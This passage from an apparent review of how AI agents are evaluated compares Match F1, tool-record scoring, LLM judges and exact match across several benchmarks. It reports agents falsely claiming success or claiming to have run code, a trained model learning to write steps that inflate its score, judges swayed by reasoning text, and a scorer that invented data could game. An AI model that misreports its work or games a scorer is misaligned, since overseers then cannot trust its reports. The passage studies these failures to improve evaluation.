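Match F1 also depends heavily on how many steps a model writes. GPT-5 wrote 5.29 on average, so on a typical question it could score at most 2 × 5.29 / (5.29 + 11.6) = 0.63, and it scored 0.612. GPT-5-mini wrote 7.57 steps and scored 0.773 out of a possible 0.79. Barrios and Jin found that 19 of 20 models covered far fewer reference steps than they could have, which they call cherry-picking, but Match F1 penalizes leaving out an obvious step as much as skipping a necessary one. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy of all 20 models, at 57.99%, but its Match F1 was slightly lower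 than that of Gemma3-4B, a small model with an accuracy of 28.65%.

### Checking the tool record

The software that runs an agent can log every search the agent makes and every file it opens, so the log doesn't depend on the agent's own account. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) scores this log against a list of what the agent had to check and what it was allowed to use. Suppose the question is whether an employee could have known on 5 March that a customer might leave. An agent that answers "yes" because of a report from 12 March may be right, but it has relied on evidence the employee couldn't have seen.

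GroundEval has three kinds of question, each with its own weights for the answer and the trajectory.

| Question | What the tool record should show | Weight of answer | Weight of trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did something happen? | The agent searched the places where evidence would be | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Could this person have known? | The agent used only records that the person could open at the time | 0.40 | 0.60 |
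| Would the effect have occurred without the cause? | The agent retrieved evidence of both events | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If A is the answer score, T the trajectory score and v the rate at which tool calls broke the access rules, the total is

(w_A × A + w_T × T) × (1 − v)².

An agent that breaks the rules in a quarter of its calls therefore keeps only 56% of its score.

In Flynt's main example, the agent had to find out whether anyone had created a page involving an employee called Jamie on a simulated company's Confluence wiki on 2 March 2026. The page existed, but the agent never opened it and replied that there was none. It scored 0 for the answer and 0.273 for the trajectory, for a combined score of 0.191. Flynt then gave the question and the agent's reply to two other models. Kimi-K2.6 scored the reply 0.90 and praised the agent for checking "all Confluence activity on that date". ChatGPT-5.5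 gave it 0.85.

This shows that a judge can't verify a search from a description of it. But the agent's answer was wrong, so comparing it with the gold answer would have caught this mistake without the tool record. In the abstract, Flynt attributes the agent's score of 0.000 to the missing page, but that figure is the answer score. The agent also got the answer wrong in the paper's other two worked examples, so none of them shows a correct answer based on invalid evidence, which is the problem GroundEval was designed to catch.

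The full test had 96 questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got higher answer scores without tools than with them on two of the three kinds of question: 0.487 against 0.359 on whether something happened, and 0.220 against 0.063 on causes. Flynt suggests that the wording may give some answers away. This resembles the closed-book result on AssistantBench, but here the trajectory score would put the agent with tools ahead. On questions about whether something happened, an agent that used no tools and got no trajectory credit would have a total of 0.3 × 0.487 = 0.15, while the agent with tools scored 0.40.

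The weights could reward a different shortcut, which is to open every expected file without using the contents. On these questions, a perfect trajectory with a wrong answer scores 0.70, and a right answer with no valid search scores 0.30. Flynt didn't test whether people would agree with the scores. The same record always gets the same score, but that score is only as good as the list of required evidence. The software drafts this list from a previous run, and a human reviewer has to add anything that run missed.

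### Having a language model read the run

An LLM judge doesn't need a list of required steps or evidence. In the simplest version tested in *AgentRewardBench*, the judge receives the user's request, the agent's reasoning and actions, and the final web page as text or a screenshot. It then decides whether the agent succeeded, caused side effects, or repeated the same actions without making progress.

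Six experts labelled 1,302 runs from five web benchmarks. A second expert relabelled some of them and agreed on success in 89.3% of cases. The best judge, based on GPT-4o, recognised 83.1% of the runs that the experts considered successful, but only 69.8% of the runs it passed were successful. For the benchmarks' own rules, the figures were 55.9% and 83.8%. The judge was too lenient and the rules were too strict, as the success rates on WebArena show.

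| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | WebArena's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

Both the judge and the rules ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts scored GPT-4o nine points higher, so replacing the rules with the judge would not have corrected the ranking. In some of its errors, the judge accepted the agent's false claims. When a user asked for the product in the second row and second column, Qwen2.5-VL opened one from the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge, which had no screenshot, repeated the claim.

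On AssistantBench, experts confirmed only 25% of the runs the official scorer had passed, compared with 77.8% of those the judge had passed. Agents rarely succeed on that benchmark, so these percentages probably come from few runs, but they fit the earlier evidence that the benchmark's partial credit rewards bad answers.

A judge can do better with the full record and precise instructions. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) made 300 faulty versions of 100 correct runs at a simulated support desk, each with a single error. In one, the agent issued a refund without checking that the customer was eligible, but its reply to the customer stayed the same. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of such hidden faults, depending on their type. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty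 runs from correct ones.

When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it caught all 200 hidden faults and raised no false alarms on the 100 correct runs. It did much worse on errors in the reply itself, flagging only nine of the 50 runs in which the agent's reply included an invented promise. These runs were also short and contained one deliberate error each, so they were easier to check than a real agent's long, messy record.

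### What judges do with the agent's reasoning

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, April 2026) tested whether judges become more accurate when they can read the reasoning behind an answer. Models answered 500 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. Other models then judged each answer twice, once with the reasoning and once without it, and had no gold answer to compare against. The table shows how often four judges passed an answer and how often their verdicts were right, first without the reasoning and then with it.

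| Judge | Pass rate, Qwen3-8B's answers (23.2% correct) | Judge's accuracy | Pass rate, DeepSeek-V3.1's answers (46.4% correct) | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% → 88.0% | 58.2% → 33.2% | 46.6% → 94.2% | 75.8% → 50.6% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% → 41.2% | 74.0% → 74.0% | 52.8% → 91.6% | 88.0% → 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% → 35.4% | 63.4% → 76.2% | 46.0% → 95.8% | 80.4% → 49.0% |
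| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% → 18.8% | 75.8% → 84.0% | 48.8% → 69.8% | 90.0% → 55.8% |

After reading Qwen3-8B's reasoning, the weak judge accepted far more wrong answers, whereas DeepSeek and Claude became more accurate as judges. But DeepSeek's reasoning misled all four judges. GPT-4o judged 88% of DeepSeek's answers correctly before reading the reasoning and barely half afterward.

Even the improvements are less impressive given that a judge that rejected every one of Qwen3-8B's answers would be right 76.8% of the time. Only Claude with the reasoning did better, partly by rejecting more answers. It rejected about 44% of the correct answers with the reasoning, up from about 9% without it.

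Judges' scores also changed with parts of the reasoning that were irrelevant to the answer. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements at the start, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers hadn't changed. Putting the statements at the end lowered it only to 39.2%.

The prompt required the judges to give a verdict without any reasoning of their own, which may have made them easier to mislead. A benchmark with gold answers can also give them to the judge, so the experiment is more relevant to open-ended tasks without a gold answer, where developers rely on judges most.

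### Why written reasoning may not show how an answer was reached

A model generates its written reasoning the same way it generates its answer. It may recall the answer and then write a derivation that leads to it, or work out something important without writing it down. The text can look the same in either case. In Arcuschin and colleagues' example from the Putnam competition, the model claimed to have ruled out cases it had never examined. That example is unusual only because the gap was easy to see.

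The models that wrote CRYSTAL's reference steps were shown the correct answer, so the steps are explanations of a known answer. A model that guesses correctly and then justifies its guess is doing much the same task, so its steps could match the reference steps well. Match F1 measures how complete an explanation is, but it can't detect whether the model reached the answer before or after working out the explanation.

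Training on such a score may widen the gap. Barrios and Jin trained small models with a reward of 0.65 + 0.35 × F1 for a correct answer and 0.105 × F1 for a wrong one, where F1 measures how well the written steps match the reference. One of them, InternVL3.5-4B, improved from 37.61% to 45.76% accuracy. Its Match F1 nearly doubled, from 0.432 to 0.833, and it wrote an average of 9.49 steps instead of 3.75. Its Match F1 was then higher than GPT-5-mini's, although GPT-5-mini's accuracy was almost ten percentage points higher. The model had evidently learned to write steps that score well, and its reasoning probably improved much less than its Match F1 did.

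Agents can also misreport their actions. In a run from *AgentRewardBench*, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter but wrote that it had succeeded. The judge accepted this and passed the run. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing only an agent's written reasoning could change a judge's verdict.

Flynt avoids this problem by ignoring the agent's reasoning and scoring only what it searched, opened and cited. The tool record shows that an agent opened a file, but not whether the contents affected its answer. Developers could test this by changing the relevant fact in the file and running the task again. If the answer stays the same, the agent didn't use the file. The matched refund requests suggested for τ-bench work the same way.

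### How ComtradeBench gave invented data full marks

Even a rubric applied by a program can be easy to satisfy. In ComtradeBench, an agent downloads records from a simulated trade-statistics service that sometimes fails or returns duplicates. The agent must retry failed requests, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the cleaned records with a description of the data and a log of its work. The original scorer was a program that awarded up to 100 points across six categories.

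Zhang and colleagues, some of whom had created the benchmark, ran three prepared submissions through this scorer. One had no records, one had 2,345 invented records, and one had the 2,345 correct records. Each came with the same tidy log and a description that matched its number of records.

| Category | Maximum | Empty | Invented | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 30 | 18.00 | 30.00 | 30.00 |
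| Completeness | 15 | 15.00 | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| Robustness | 15 | 15.00 | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| Efficiency | 15 | 7.50 | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| Data quality | 15 | 5.00 | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| Observability (quality of the log) | 10 | 4.33 | 8.67 | 8.67 |
| **Total, out of 1** | | **0.648** | **0.987** | **0.987** |
| **Set F1** | | **0.000** | **0.000** | **1.000** |

None of the categories compared the records with the true ones, although their names suggest a thorough check. "Correctness" checked that the number of records matched the number the agent had declared. "Robustness" gave points for logging a retry, whether or not the retry had retrieved anything. In a separate test, correct records with a contradictory description lost 0.398 points, while invented records with a good description lost nothing. The empty submission's 0.648 is far above the 38% that a do-nothing agent got on τ-bench's airline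 tasks, although an agent would have to write a log to get that score.

Set F1 counts duplicates as wrong items, so an agent that submits all 25 records in a task plus two duplicates scores 50 / 52 = 0.96. Invented records earn no credit. A program generates the data, so it has the complete set of true records and can compute the score without a judge.

The benchmark's standard scaffold was also a problem, because it left the model almost nothing to decide. It retried failed requests, removed duplicates and summary rows, and submitted the result. On the published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a simple script without a language model scored 96.8. To separate the effects of the scorer and the scaffold, Zhang and colleagues ran seven models on a task with duplicate records, first with the standard scaffold and then with one that left these decisions to the model. They scored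 every run with both the rubric and set F1.

| Scaffold | Model | Set F1 | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | All seven models | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| Model decides | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| Model decides | Claude Fable 5 | 1.000 | 0.902 |
| Model decides | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.000 | 0.781 |
| Model decides | GPT-5 | 1.000 | 0.768 |
| Model decides | GPT-4o | 0.400 | 0.614 |
| Model decides | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.000 | 0.523 |
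| Model decides | GPT-4o-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |

With the standard scaffold, changing the scorer did not change the ranking, because all seven models submitted identical data. When the models made the decisions, the rubric separated them, but often for the wrong reasons. It gave GPT-5 only 0.768 for perfect data and Llama 0.523 for submissions with no correct records. Only set F1 with the new scaffold showed which models had done the task. Four models still tied at 1.000, because the task was easy for them.

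A larger experiment used the new scaffold and set F1 on five tasks, with ten versions of each. Average scores for the eight models ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-7B. Models with similar averages could still have very different worst runs. GPT-5 averaged 0.930 but scored zero in one run, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.924 and never fell below 0.787.

These scores measure whether an agent can complete a data-handling job, which is a narrower ability than careful reasoning. Llama could fetch most of the records but submitted an empty file. GPT-4o began every run of the duplicates task by requesting page 0 from a service whose pages start at 1. In 14 of 30 repeat runs, it tried page 1 after a few rejections and then got everything right. In the other 16, it kept making the same request, partly because the error message included an instruction to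 retry, then submitted no records and accurately logged the failure. Set F1 gives those 16 runs a score of zero, the same score it gives 2,345 invented records.

Set F1 also failed on a task with 750 records. Models could not submit them all within their output limits, which capped the score at 0.26 or 0.46 depending on the model, and Zhang and colleagues excluded the task from their averages. The record identifiers may be another weakness, because each consists of the task's name and a running number. If the scorer compares only identifiers, an agent that noticed the pattern could submit records it had never downloaded. Comparing each record's values as well would prevent this.

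### The case for process evaluation

Set F1 works on ComtradeBench because the task asks only for the records. In medicine, law or finance, people may also need to know that an agent followed an approved procedure. In the position paper *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Findings of EACL), Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks for such work should score the process too. An agent can reach a correct answer despite skipping a check or relying on an outdated fact from memory, and the same habit may cause harm on the next case. If something goes wrong, a record of each step helps people find the cause. Gritta and colleagues also point out that answers change over time, while the skills of searching, reading sources and calculating carry over between tasks.

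One proposed method uses a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each task. An LLM judge answers them after reading the agent's full trajectory, and the compliance score is the share of "yes" answers. Developers can give important steps more weight. In one task, the agent must find how many points Formula One drivers over 28 scored in a particular race. Its 12 checklist questions include whether the agent looked up the 2012 race calendar, identified the right race and used code to add up the points.

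GPT-4.1 got the answer right and scored 84 for compliance, losing points only because it added up the numbers without running code. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 but got the answer wrong because it failed to identify the right drivers. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 25. It skipped the race calendar, chose the wrong race and falsely claimed to have run code for the final sum. Scoring only the final answer would give GPT-4.1-mini, which made one mistake in a careful search, the same zero as o3-mini, which invented much of its research.

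The example also shows that a checklist can be too strict. Five drivers' points are easy to add, and few users would mind if an agent did so without code. Whether this counts as a shortcut depends on what the developers want to test, as with Ren and colleagues' objection to numerical search. Gritta and colleagues leave that decision to experts in each field.

Their judges agreed with people more often than those in AgentRewardBench, probably because "did the agent use a search tool?" is easier to answer than "did the agent succeed?" GPT-4.1 matched human answers on 95.6% of the checklist items for 15 tasks from GAIA and 98.1% for five new tasks. For o3-mini, the figures were 91.3% and 74.1%. About 69% of the answers across the three agents were "yes", so a judge that always said "yes" would have agreed with people about 69% of the time. On the new tasks, o3-mini did barely better than that.

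With only 20 tasks, the study can show that the method is feasible but not how well compliance predicts success. On the GAIA tasks, o3-mini answered six of 15 correctly with a compliance score of 44, while GPT-4.1-mini answered five correctly with a score of 70. The method also takes a lot of labor and computation. People had to write 133 checklist items for the 20 tasks, and a judge may have to read hundreds of thousands of tokens for a single run.

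### The case for keeping exact match

Unlike exact match, an LLM judge can give the same answer different scores, even if its model and prompt stay the same. When Mohammadi repeated part of the support-desk experiment two months later with a newer version of the software that runs the model, the reply-only judge flagged 20% to 26% of the hidden faults instead of 34% to 76%. A benchmark that used this judge would have reported a large change in the agents' performance even though the agents were the same.

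Comparing strings or records also takes almost no compute. Zhang and colleagues' audit of three benchmarks' scorers took a few seconds. Neither fluent reasoning nor an agent's false claim of success can influence such a scorer. In AgentRewardBench, the official rules were right about 83.8% of the runs they passed, while none of the 12 LLM judges reached 70%.

A string comparison can also be flexible. Zhang and colleagues tested GAIA's scorer on five types of answer. It accepted all five correct answers and all five variants with different spacing, capitals or units, and it rejected all five invented ones. They also classified the scorers of nine agent benchmarks and found that only ComtradeBench's mainly rewarded the form of a submission. Six compared the result with a known answer or a required final state.

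Reproducible scores can still be wrong. The rules in AgentRewardBench missed 44% of the successful runs, including one in which the agent gave the correct answer, Acadia National Park, in a full sentence instead of the name alone. Scores can also be too high, as Xu and colleagues' comparison on ReactBench showed. But errors in a fixed rule are easy to find and repair, because anyone can rerun the scorer on the same answers and see which it gets wrong.

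A benchmark can use exact match to score the answer and a separate measure to score the process, but combining the two scores into one number loses information. In the Formula One task, GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 for compliance and 0 for its answer, so a developer would know to look for a mistake late in a careful search. The average of these scores, 48.5, would hide this, because an agent that guessed the right answer and did almost none of the work would have about the same average.
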